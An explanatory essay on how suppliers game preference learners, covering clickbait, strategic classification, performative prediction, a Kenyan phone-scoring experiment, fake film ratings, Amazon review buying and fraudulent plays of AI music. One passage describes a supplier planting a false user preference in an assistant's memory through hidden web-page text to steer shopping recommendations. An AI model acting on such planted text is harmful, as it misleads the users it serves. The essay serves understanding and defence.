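# How content suppliers exploit systems that learn what users want

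## What a preference learner is, and how suppliers can affect what it learns

A preference learner is a system that uses evidence to estimate what a user wants, then chooses content, products or actions to match. Examples include the recommender behind a YouTube homepage, a search engine that reorders its results according to which links people open, and an AI assistant that suggests a camera based on earlier conversations with its user. These systems mostly choose among things that other people made, such as videos, articles, web pages and product listings. A supplier is anyone who gains when the learner chooses their content, product or listing.

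Suppliers notice what the learner picks, and many change their material in response. Some changes help the user, as when a shop improves a product, but others help only the supplier. Researchers usually study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) traces its use from search engines and recommenders to systems that write their own answers to questions.

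### Users, learners and suppliers

Users want something worth their time or money. User welfare is the value they get from what they see or buy, not how often they click or how long they stay.

Suppliers want the learner to choose them for various reasons. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) mentions vendors who want sales, creators who live on advertising income, and writers who mostly want ideas to spread.

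The learner's only objective is the one its operator gave it, and the operator is usually a company concerned with revenue. Even an operator that wants to benefit users can fail to do so. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to maximize the user's benefit but can observe only engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, shares and replies. Because people often act on impulse in ways they don't want to, users in the model can spend long sessions on the platform and get little from them. A change to the platform can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. So there is a gap between what the learner measures and what the user wants even before suppliers do anything.

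### How a learner infers taste

Preference learners infer what users want mostly from their behavior. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube listed clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes as signals. The system also compares viewers. If people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz videos, it may recommend jazz videos to you even if you have never watched one. X ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, according to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the company's release of its code in January 2026.

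A learner can also use what users tell it directly. Boutilier and colleagues describe systems in which users rate an item, choose between two items, or state the price or color they want. Some let users criticize a suggestion and request, for example, a cheaper restaurant.

AI assistants also learn from what users say. When ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024, it stored facts mainly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, a background process began to draw on past chats as well. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a more capable version of that process. The resulting memory holds instructions about how to respond, preferences the user stated ("I'm vegetarian"), and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco.

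None of this measures satisfaction directly. Boutilier and colleagues point out that nobody can observe how much a listener enjoyed a playlist. The value of a camera also depends on whether its owner wanted it for vacations or for photographing children at sports.

### Why the inference assumes that items do not change

Boutilier and colleagues describe a simplified recommender that shows where the assumption comes in. It represents each user *u* and each item *c* as a vector, or list of numbers. The user's affinity for the item is the product *u·c*, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The recommender gives each user the item with the largest product. In practice nobody knows *u*, so the system has to estimate it from the user's responses to past items.

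Suppose a tennis fan has always clicked on videos with "Wimbledon highlights" in the title, and those videos have always contained match footage. The record doesn't show whether the fan likes the footage or the title. As long as the two appear together, an estimate of the fan's preferences based only on the title will predict well. That estimate fails once someone with no footage starts using the words. The inference depends on items staying as they were in the record, but the learner's own choices give suppliers a reason to change them.

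A supplier can break the assumption simply by leaving. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, five users are closest in taste to one creator and three others to a second, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. A recommender that matches everyone to the nearest creator loses the second creator after one round, which leaves three users permanently much worse off. If it instead sends the second creator one of the first creator's five users, who is nearly indifferent between the two, each creator has four users and both stay.

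Simulations give some idea of how much harm the assumption can do. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) varied a learner's regularization, a setting that makes the learner fit its data less closely as it is raised. In one simulated market with fixed content, users did best when the setting was 10 or higher. Once creators could respond, the best value fell to between 0 and 1, depending on how the platform rewarded them. In a second market, made up of niche tastes, the two best values hardly differed, so an operator who ignores suppliers will not always choose a bad setting.

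Problems can start even when the learner does not update. *CHASE* (2026) kept an AI ranker fixed while simulated creators adapted to it for 20 rounds in six subject areas. The features that the ranker rewarded became a poorer guide to independently judged quality, although how this unfolded varied a lot by subject. This is evidence about incentives in a simulation, and deployed search systems have many other parts.

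### Three things a supplier can alter

A supplier can alter an item's description or features, the evidence the learner uses to estimate preferences, and an assistant's instructions or memories. ChatGPT's shopping feature is exposed to all three kinds of alteration. This matters commercially because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products, according to a November 2025 statement by OpenAI.

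Suppliers usually write the descriptions of their own items. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT considers prices, product descriptions and other data from outside providers, and merchants can apply to send their product data directly. Older platforms work in much the same way. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, note that vendors provide the photographs of Airbnb rentals, the thumbnails of YouTube videos and the product text on Amazon. In their model of clickbait, each vendor freely chooses how likely its item is to attract a click, while the value that users find after clicking stays fixed. A publisher whose readers get an AI-written answer instead of a list of links may compete for a citation in that answer rather than a high rank, but it can still do so by changing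 its own text.

Evidence means the clicks, ratings and reviews themselves. Boutilier and colleagues mention fans who post glowing reviews so that a favorite item will reach more people, and a supplier can pay people to do the same. ChatGPT may summarize reviews from public websites, and OpenAI states that it does not verify reviews or ratings. Descriptions and evidence can overlap, since an exaggerated headline changes the description and the clicks it attracts are recorded as evidence.

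Instructions and memories matter because an assistant applies them directly. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a shopper who has said they dislike clowns looks for a dog costume, and ChatGPT may leave out the clown costumes. A false note that the shopper trusts a certain brand could work the same way, and a supplier might plant one through hidden text on a web page. One sentence in memory may be enough to affect many later recommendations, whereas a supplier's few fake clicks have to outweigh everyone else's real ones.

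Suppliers can often find out what a learner rewards. YouTube tells creators on a help page which signals count, and advises them to ask "Does my audience like this?" rather than whether the algorithm does. Elon Musk promised that X would republish its recommendation code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed.

### Two articles and a headline

A change of wording can lead a learner to favor an article that satisfies fewer readers, as this example with invented numbers shows. A site can display one of two articles. Article A gets 30 clicks per 100 displays and satisfies 80% of its readers. Article B gets 25 clicks per 100 displays and satisfies only 40%. The learner counts clicks, so it ranks A first. Then B's publisher writes a more exciting headline, B rises to 50 clicks, and the learner ranks B first.

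| Per 100 displays | Clicks | Satisfied | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Article B, original headline | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Article B, new headline | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The learner now ranks B first. For every 100 displays, the site gets 20 more clicks, but its users get four fewer satisfying reads and 24 more disappointing ones. B would need 60 clicks to satisfy as many readers as A does, and 36 of those 60 readers would be disappointed.

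The new headline is an example of gaming, which is a change that raises a supplier's chance of selection without making the item better for the user. Quality investment is a costly change that makes the item better. Suppose B's publisher had instead hired a good reporter and raised satisfaction from 40% to 80%. Readers would notice the improvement only after clicking, so B would still get 25 clicks and rank second.

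Quality can also raise engagement, since a good article may earn shares and return visits. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, assume that quality and gaming both raise engagement, but that gaming does so at a lower cost to the creator. They define gaming more strictly, as tricks that harm users. A creator's payoff in their model is the probability of recommendation minus the cost of making the content. Users limit gaming by refusing content that would leave them worse off than consuming nothing.

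A best response is the action that benefits a party most, given the learner's rule and what everyone else does. If headlines cost nothing and the top article gets all the displays, the exciting headline is B's best response to a learner that counts clicks. Suppose A's publisher then exaggerates too, and A reaches 55 clicks. Everyone the article suits was already clicking, so the 25 extra readers all leave disappointed. A regains the top spot, with 24 satisfied readers and 31 disappointed ones.

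This is an equilibrium, a state in which no supplier gains by changing its action alone. If A returned to its plain headline, it would lose first place to B, and B cannot regain first place with either of its headlines. A, the better article, ranks first, but users have a worse experience than they did at the start.

Regret is the total value that a learner loses compared with a stated ideal, so it depends heavily on which ideal is chosen. If each satisfied reader counts as +1 and each disappointed reader as −1, article A was worth 18 per 100 displays under its plain headline and is worth −7 under the exaggerated one, while B with its new headline is worth −10. A learner that shows A has no regret compared with the best article now on offer, but it loses 25 points per 100 displays compared with A under its original headline. Regret measured in clicks would not reflect this loss. Kleine Buening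 and colleagues use the more demanding kind of ideal in their measure of "strategic regret", which compares the learner with the best item described in the way that would best serve the learner's objective.

YouTube's early recommender treated a click as a strong sign of satisfaction. In 2011 the company learned that people were clicking on titles and thumbnails that promised match footage, only to find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. It added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views immediately fell 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewers don't answer a survey about every video, so a model predicts what they would have said, and the company holds back some real answers to check those predictions.

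### Users who act strategically, and platforms that manipulate

Gaming by suppliers is easy to confuse with users changing their own behavior to influence an algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a Facebook user who skips an interesting post for fear of being shown too many like it. Platforms commonly assume that behavior is exogenous, meaning that a response depends on the user and the item and not on the algorithm that selected it. This user's response does depend on the algorithm, so data gathered under one algorithm is a poor guide to what the same person would do under another.

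It is unclear how often users behave strategically. Boutilier and colleagues expect little of it, whereas Cen and colleagues cite a lab experiment in which more than half of the participants consciously adapted to online platforms. They disagree partly over what counts as strategic, because Boutilier and colleagues would class much of this adaptation as ordinary planning. The user's motive also differs from a supplier's. Someone who skips a post to improve their own feed is trying to give the learner useful information, and Cen and colleagues find that a platform with a fixed algorithm can benefit from such behavior when its interests are close enough to the user's.

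Platforms can also work against their own users, even if every supplier is honest. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that maximizes engagement and users who find some content tempting but unrewarding. Users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm toward what they value by refusing the tempting items, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. An extra button that takes a little effort to press, and so signals real disinterest, makes the steering much easier.

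Here the operator could fix the problem by choosing a different objective, whereas gaming by suppliers can defeat an operator whose objective is already right. The distinction between operator and supplier is less clear when an online store arranges its pages to influence a customer's shopping agent, but the store is a supplier in that relationship because it wants the agent to choose its goods. OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects product results independently, that they are not ads, and that its partnerships do not influence them. Those assurances cover OpenAI's own conduct toward its users, not what merchants put in their descriptions or who wrote the reviews.

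## When people adapt to a scoring rule: the theory and a field test in Kenya

A merchant who writes a product description for ChatGPT is in much the same position as someone applying for a loan or a school place. In each case, a system scores features that the person can partly change, and the person gains from a good score. Computer scientists and economists developed the theory of such situations mainly around applicants. In the first field experiment to test it, researchers paid phone owners in Kenya to fool an app.

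*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school quite well, so an admissions office might use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy hundreds and never open them. Strategic classification has since become a field of its own, the study of prediction rules whose subjects change their features, at some expense or effort, to get a better result.

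### The published rule and the response to it

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the learner first publishes a rule *f* that labels each person +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). A person with true features *x* can then present different features *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)*, and picks the *y* that maximizes *f(y) − c(x, y)*. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a person who would be rejected changes the features they present if some accepted *y* has a cost below 2, and otherwise presents *x*.

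The learner's payoff is the share of people whose label, assigned after they adapt, is right for their original features. The school wants to admit the children it would have chosen before anyone bought books to get in. Because the learner can predict how people will respond, it can look for the rule that is most accurate after they adapt.

Suppose a school uses an entrance exam, and a score of 60 without coaching marks a qualified applicant. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs *k* = 0.1 in coaching that teaches nothing except how to score points. Nobody will pay more than 1 for a place, so nobody will buy more than 1/*k* = 10 points. If the school admits everyone who scores at least 60, all the applicants who would have scored between 50 and 60 without coaching buy enough points to get in.

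To fix this, the school raises the line by 1/*k*, to 70. Reaching it would now cost applicants with an honest score below 60 more than a place is worth, so they give up. Applicants with an honest score between 60 and 70 can still reach it, and the school once again admits only the qualified. But an applicant with an honest score of 62 now has to buy eight points, for 0.8. Ten qualified applicants spread evenly between 60 and 70 would spend about 5 in total, half of what their places are worth.

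So the rule is perfectly accurate, but honest people now pay for the coaching instead of those who were faking. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2018) studies this "social burden", which arises when a learner is optimized only for accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a setting that trades some accuracy for better results for the people being scored.

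Checking applicants is another way to spare the honest ones. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that the theory has neglected the risk of an audit. Suppose the school leaves its line at 60 and investigates one admitted applicant in ten. To deter someone just short of 60, it needs a penalty worth about nine school places, on top of the loss of the place. With a penalty that large, nobody fakes, and qualified applicants bear no extra burden. A platform that deals with the same suppliers repeatedly can also punish them over time.

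All this assumes that everyone pays the same price per point. Suppose instead that one applicant pays 0.05 and another pays 0.2. With the line at 70, the first applicant, who is unqualified with an honest score of 51, can get in by spending 0.95. The second is qualified with an honest score of 62, but would need to spend 1.6 and stays out. No line sorts both applicants correctly. In *Improving Information*, the economists Frankel and Kartik call data like these "muddled information", in which a high score may reflect either merit or a talent for faking.

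Finding a good rule can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, which have the form max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. This is one number for where you end up minus another for where you began, or zero if the difference is negative. The exam has a cost of this kind, and for such costs the method gets as close as you like to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast algorithm can always find even a local optimum, roughly a rule that small changes cannot improve, unless two classes of problems called P and PLS turn out to be the same.

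These are worst cases, and a rough method can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested theirs on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link, so the method treats the link as hard to change. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and its estimates of how hard things are to change were quite inaccurate.

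### Telling gaming from improvement

Hardt and colleagues count every change of features as gaming, because the learner in their model is judged only on how well it classifies people as they were beforehand. This is too harsh on a student who raises an exam score by studying. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) acknowledge in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that their model has the same limit and would need an extension to cover behavior that changes the outcome itself.

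The distinction matters because it reverses the right response. If the coaching in the exam example taught real skills, the applicants who climbed from 55 to 60 would now be qualified, and a school that raised its line to 70 would reject them even though its own rule had prompted them to improve. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan therefore ask a different question from Hardt and colleagues, which is how a rule can lead people to put their effort into something useful.

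To answer it, the learner has to know what causes what. Homes with many books may produce good students because children read the books. Or educated parents may both own books and help with homework, in which case extra books would not raise grades. Both explanations fit the same records, so no amount of past data on books and grades can show which is right. The school would have to give books to some families at random, or find other evidence about the effect of adding books. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt made this argument in their 2020 paper *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

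Long product descriptions may be associated with good products only because careful sellers write them, much as videos with "Wimbledon highlights" in the title once tended to contain match footage. A store's old sales records do not show whether a ranking that rewards length will lead sellers to add useful detail or padding.

### When the data depend on the model

Strategic behavior is one of several ways a model can change what it predicts. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, without anyone trying to fool the forecaster. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they are later trained on. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues with starting the field.

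They write the data as *D(θ)*, a distribution that depends on the model's parameters *θ*. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that results from its use. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. They call a model optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model might produce data that is easier to predict.

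Most operators just retrain on fresh data every so often. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough. The sensitivity, *ε*, is how far the data shift for a given change in the model. Strong convexity, *γ*, is how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and smoothness, *β*, is a cap on how fast the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining moves the model by at most *εβ/γ* times as much as the round before. If *ε* is less than *γ/β*, the steps keep shrinking and the model settles. Otherwise it may never settle.

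Perdomo and colleagues also ran a credit simulation. According to *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024), it used a public dataset that records whether borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt and features such as the share of their credit limit they had used. The model stabilized under repeated retraining when the simulated borrowers responded weakly to it, but not when they responded strongly.

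The same thing happens in a simple example. A lender wants to predict borrowers' reliability, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It observes a behavior that exactly matches reliability when nobody has a reason to change it, and it predicts reliability as a constant plus the behavior times a weight *w*. Borrowers want a high prediction. A borrower who fakes *m* units of the behavior gains *wm* and loses *m²*/(2*g*), where *g* is the borrower's gaming ability, so the best response is *m* = *gw*. If the lender doubles the weight, borrowers fake twice as much.

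If all borrowers had the same *g*, they would all move up by the same amount and the lender could subtract it. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability. If those differences have variance *v* and are unrelated to reliability, the lender's average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *vw*⁴. The first term is information the lender gives up by using a weight below 1, and the second is noise from unequal faking. With *v* = 2, the possible policies compare as follows.

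| The lender's policy | Weight *w* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the behavior | 0 | 1.00 |
| Train once, on data from before the rule | 1 | 2.00 |
| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Allow for the response in advance | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Training once is worse than ignoring the data. Repeated retraining moves the weight from 1 to 0.33, then 0.82, then 0.43, in narrowing swings that settle at 0.59. If gaming ability varies much more, with *v* = 18, the lender instead ends up alternating between weights of about 0.94 and 0.06.

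Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found a more extreme version of this in a simulation with three behaviors. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining lowered the second figure to 1,491, the next round raised it to 4,215, and the rule was still fluctuating after a thousand rounds. A rule that allowed for the response in advance had an error of 6.86. The researchers chose the numbers to make manipulation do a lot of damage, so the size of the gap means little. The more important result is that after every round the retrained rule looked accurate on the data it had just learned from, so an operator who checked only those data would have seen nothing wrong.

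*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* raises a similar doubt about another common check, calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The paper proves that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk of any model under consideration. For example, a homepage could promote each video in proportion to its forecast, so that a video given a 50% chance of success succeeds half the time and one given 90% succeeds nine times in ten. Every forecast would be calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has the largest average squared error, 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none. Reducing the error to zero in this way would still provide no information about which videos were worth watching.

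### Why a learner should underweight data that people can manipulate

In the lending example, the best weight, 0.50, is lower than the weight at which retraining settles. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that this holds much more widely. The more strongly a decision depends on a piece of data, the more people manipulate it, and the less it reveals. A learner that takes this into account sets the weight below its own statistical estimate.

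That policy is hard to stick to. Once the lender uses a weight of 0.50, borrowers fake less and their behavior becomes more informative. An analyst studying the new data will find that a weight of 0.67 fits better and would cut the error from 0.375 to 0.33. But if the lender switches to 0.67, borrowers respond to the new weight and the error rises to 0.51. This is why Frankel and Kartik say the learner must commit to its policy and deliberately leave some of the information in its data unused.

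Frankel and Kartik give Google's search results and Amazon's product rankings as examples where a single designer could make such a commitment. Competing lenders who use the same credit scores are less able to do so, because each profits from using the scores as fully as today's data allow. The market then settles at the stable weight, and it would take regulation or collusion to lower it.

Björkegren and colleagues also looked at a simpler policy than underweighting, which is to drop every feature that is easy to fake. They found that this sometimes made predictions worse, because some of those features carry useful information. In some cases the weight on such a feature should even go up. If reliable borrowers find a behavior easier to fake than unreliable ones do, the faking itself is a sign of reliability, and the learner can use it. The 0.50 in the example depends on gaming ability being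 unrelated to what the lender cares about.

### The experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. At the time of the study, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have good reason to work out the scoring. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

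Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid people based on predictions about them. Working with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, they enrolled 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as number of calls and battery level. Every week it offered each participant a "challenge" with a cash reward.

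The early challenges measured how hard each behavior is to fake. In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behavior. In others they earned money for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A given reward changed the number of texts people sent 49 times as much as it changed the number of people they called during working hours. Faking was also about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

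The researchers then trained two kinds of rule. The standard kind was a LASSO regression, a common method that keeps only the more useful predictors and assumes that behavior won't change. For the "strategy-robust" kind, they chose weights to minimize the error after people had responded to the rule, using the costs from the first stage and the same quadratic cost of faking as in the lending example. Each rule used at most three behaviors so that participants could follow it.

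For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each call a person made and 0.065 cents for each text they received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text they sent. The robust rule still paid 0.542 cents per call, but it cut the penalty for sent texts, which are very easy to change, to 0.107 cents. It also replaced the reward for received texts with a penalty of 0.121 cents on evening texts.

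In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard or a robust rule. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the whole rule and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by changing their behavior. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the traits it tried to guess.

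| Rule | Participants did not see the rule | Participants saw the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule made its error 23% larger. An operator that showed people the robust rule instead would see an error only 9.3% larger than that of the hidden standard rule. Among participants who saw the rule, the robust version's error was 11% smaller than the standard one's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule's error was also smaller, at $3.48 compared with $3.68, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

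Keeping the rule secret worked fairly well over these few weeks. People who knew only that they should look like high earners tended, if anything, to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. But they had only a week at a time and a few dollars at stake. The scam artist had months and stood to gain $30,000, and a seller on a large store has even more time and money.

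The experiment may overstate the advantage of the robust method. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they favored traits for which the two kinds of rule differed noticeably, which tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. On the other hand, the researchers' model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better, but it greatly overestimated how much manipulation would harm the standard rule. It predicted errors of $7.78 for the standard rule and $4.02 for the robust rule when people knew the rules, and the actual errors were $4.64 and $4.13.

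### Rivals, and costs that the learner does not know

The participants in Kenya did not compete with one another, and neither do the applicants in Hardt and colleagues' model, where anyone who reaches the cutoff gets in. Publishers, however, compete for the single top position on a homepage. If the school in the exam example admitted only the ten highest scorers, the cutoff would be the tenth-best score, which would depend on how many points everyone else had bought. The applicants might all pay for coaching and still finish in the order they started. Similarly, the publisher of the better article in the earlier example had no need to exaggerate its headline until its rival did. Because each supplier's best response depends on what the others do, the learner has to predict an equilibrium among them, whereas the basic theory covers only how one person responds to a rule. Lydia Liu, Nikhil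 Garg and Christian Borgs extended the theory to this kind of competition in a 2022 study of strategic ranking.

The learner in Hardt and colleagues' game also knows exactly what every change costs. In Kenya, the researchers spent months paying people to change their behavior in order to measure those costs. They also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behavior for a given reward. The costs implied by those guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. For content, the relevant costs include what a publisher pays for a misleading thumbnail or a hundred fake reviews, and the people who know those prices are mostly the sellers.

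Approximate costs are much better than none. In a simulation in the 2020 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues gave their method costs that were twice the true ones and ignored how faking one behavior affects another. The method's squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with 3,961 for a standard rule. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* goes further and assumes that the learner knows only some of the actions open to people. It judges a rule by its worst result over everything people might do, including actions unknown to the learner, and finds that simple linear rules are the best by this standard.

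Even a learner that has correctly measured the costs of adapting to its rule may not be able to rely on those measurements for long. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* starts from the observation that a learner's decisions change these costs over time. A publisher that has spent a year writing the headlines a platform rewards can write the next one with less effort, so figures from before the platform adopted its rule will understate how much the publisher can adapt.

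## Bought ratings, reviews and plays

A supplier can pay for false evidence that people like its item without changing the item or its description. Film ratings, product reviews and music plays are all for sale. The borrowers and students in the previous section changed their own features, but a supplier who buys ratings adds false records to the same data as everyone's honest ones, and the learning system has to tell them apart.

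### How fake profiles change a recommendation

Collaborative filtering recommends items by comparing people with similar tastes, as YouTube does with videos. Lam and Riedl (2004) attacked a common version of it in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. To predict how you would rate a film, this version finds up to 20 people who have rated the film and whose past ratings are most like yours. It calculates how far each of them rated the film above or below their own average, then adds a weighted average of those differences to your average rating.

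Suppose your ratings average 3.5 stars, and two users equally similar to you each rated a film one star below their own averages, so the system predicts you would give it 2.5. A supplier then adds two fake users who look just as similar to you, have an average rating of 3.6, and give the film 5. The four users' ratings now differ from their own averages by −1, −1, +1.4 and +1.4. The average difference is +0.2, so the prediction rises to 3.7.

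The fake users have to resemble real ones. In Lam and Riedl's more effective attack, the fake users rated most films near their public averages, which anyone can look up, and gave the target films 5 stars. The researchers tested this on about a million ratings from 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommender their group ran. Adding 100 fake users raised the number of the 22 target films in the average user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. The system's average error across all films rose by only 0.019 stars, so an operator watching overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

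The test favored the attacker in some ways. Ten of the 22 target films had fewer than 50 real ratings, so the fake ratings could easily outweigh the real ones. Each fake user also rated every film, for a total of about 340,000 fake ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. A simple search for accounts with thousands of ratings would have found them. The result also depended on the algorithm. In a version that looks for similar films instead of similar users, the same attack raised the number of target films in the top 40 from 0.24 to only about 0.5. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* also finds that methods based on nearest neighbors are very easy to manipulate, and it proposes others that are more resistant. Other early researchers, such as Bamshad Mobasher and colleagues in 2007, worked on telling fake profiles from honest ones.

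Coordinated rating can have legitimate aims. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had tried to influence what other people were shown. Some users do this to promote writers they believe an algorithm is suppressing. In the researchers' model, a recommender can learn too little about a minority's tastes, and a group of majority users can then improve the minority's recommendations by deliberately engaging with niche items. A detector that looks only for coordination might mistake such a campaign for a paid one.

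### The market for Amazon reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) identified Amazon products with fake reviews by watching sellers buy the reviews. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 of these groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests, although some people and requests appeared in several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products from the posts, and the researchers tracked the products' reviews, ratings and sales.

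Sellers gave reviewers search terms instead of a link, to avoid alerting Amazon. The reviewer found the product, bought it, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labeled these reviews "verified purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product.

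A fake review pays for itself with fewer extra sales when the product is cheap to make. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19 in production, taxes and fees. Each genuine sale earns $8 after Amazon's 8% commission, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost. If a better product at the same price costs $20 to make, a fake review costs about $24 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. The number of extra sales needed is (1.175 − *λ*)/(*λ* − 0.08), where *λ* is the share of the price left after production costs.

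Few of these sellers were seeking a first review for a new product. When they began recruiting, the median product already had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars, and only 94 of the 1,500 products had been on Amazon for less than a month. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average new rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, then mostly fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. But many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the reviews alone.

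To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time and gained few reviews from it. Amazon ranks products by sales, and a higher number means lower sales. The rank number of these 74 products rose by about 22%, while the number for products whose sellers recruited at other times fell by about 16%. The purge came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when shopping was changing for other reasons, but the researchers found no such gap when they repeated the comparison with imaginary purges four weeks earlier and four weeks later.

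When sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell, ratings dropped below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products listed for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. This is evidence against Chrysanthos Dellarocas's theory that good sellers can be the main buyers of fake reviews and use them much like advertising. It isn't conclusive, because ratings are a rough measure of welfare, and some customers may have given one star just to bring down an inflated average.

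Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. It seems to have chosen which to delete fairly well, even though 98% of the deleted reviews were verified purchases and they tended to be longer and have more photos than the rest. But the median delay before deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products also kept most of their gains in search rank for at least two months after the campaign. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could penalize such products by lowering their search rank, which it did not appear to be doing.

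*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who still offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook. It also describes specialized websites that organize people or bots to post them. The same reviews can mislead AI agents that rely on ratings when they shop for someone.

### Fake plays of AI-generated music

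Music services pay royalties according to plays, so a fake play can earn money even if it never changes a recommendation. Fraudsters need tracks to collect the royalties, and AI now lets them produce tracks cheaply. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for 1–3% of plays, but up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. These figures imply that fake plays of AI tracks make up at most about 2.6% of all plays on the service.

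Deezer leaves the fake plays it detects out of its royalty calculations, so those plays earn nothing. It also excludes AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. In July, PCWPlus reported that Deezer would start deleting AI tracks that were linked to fake plays or that nobody had played for six months.

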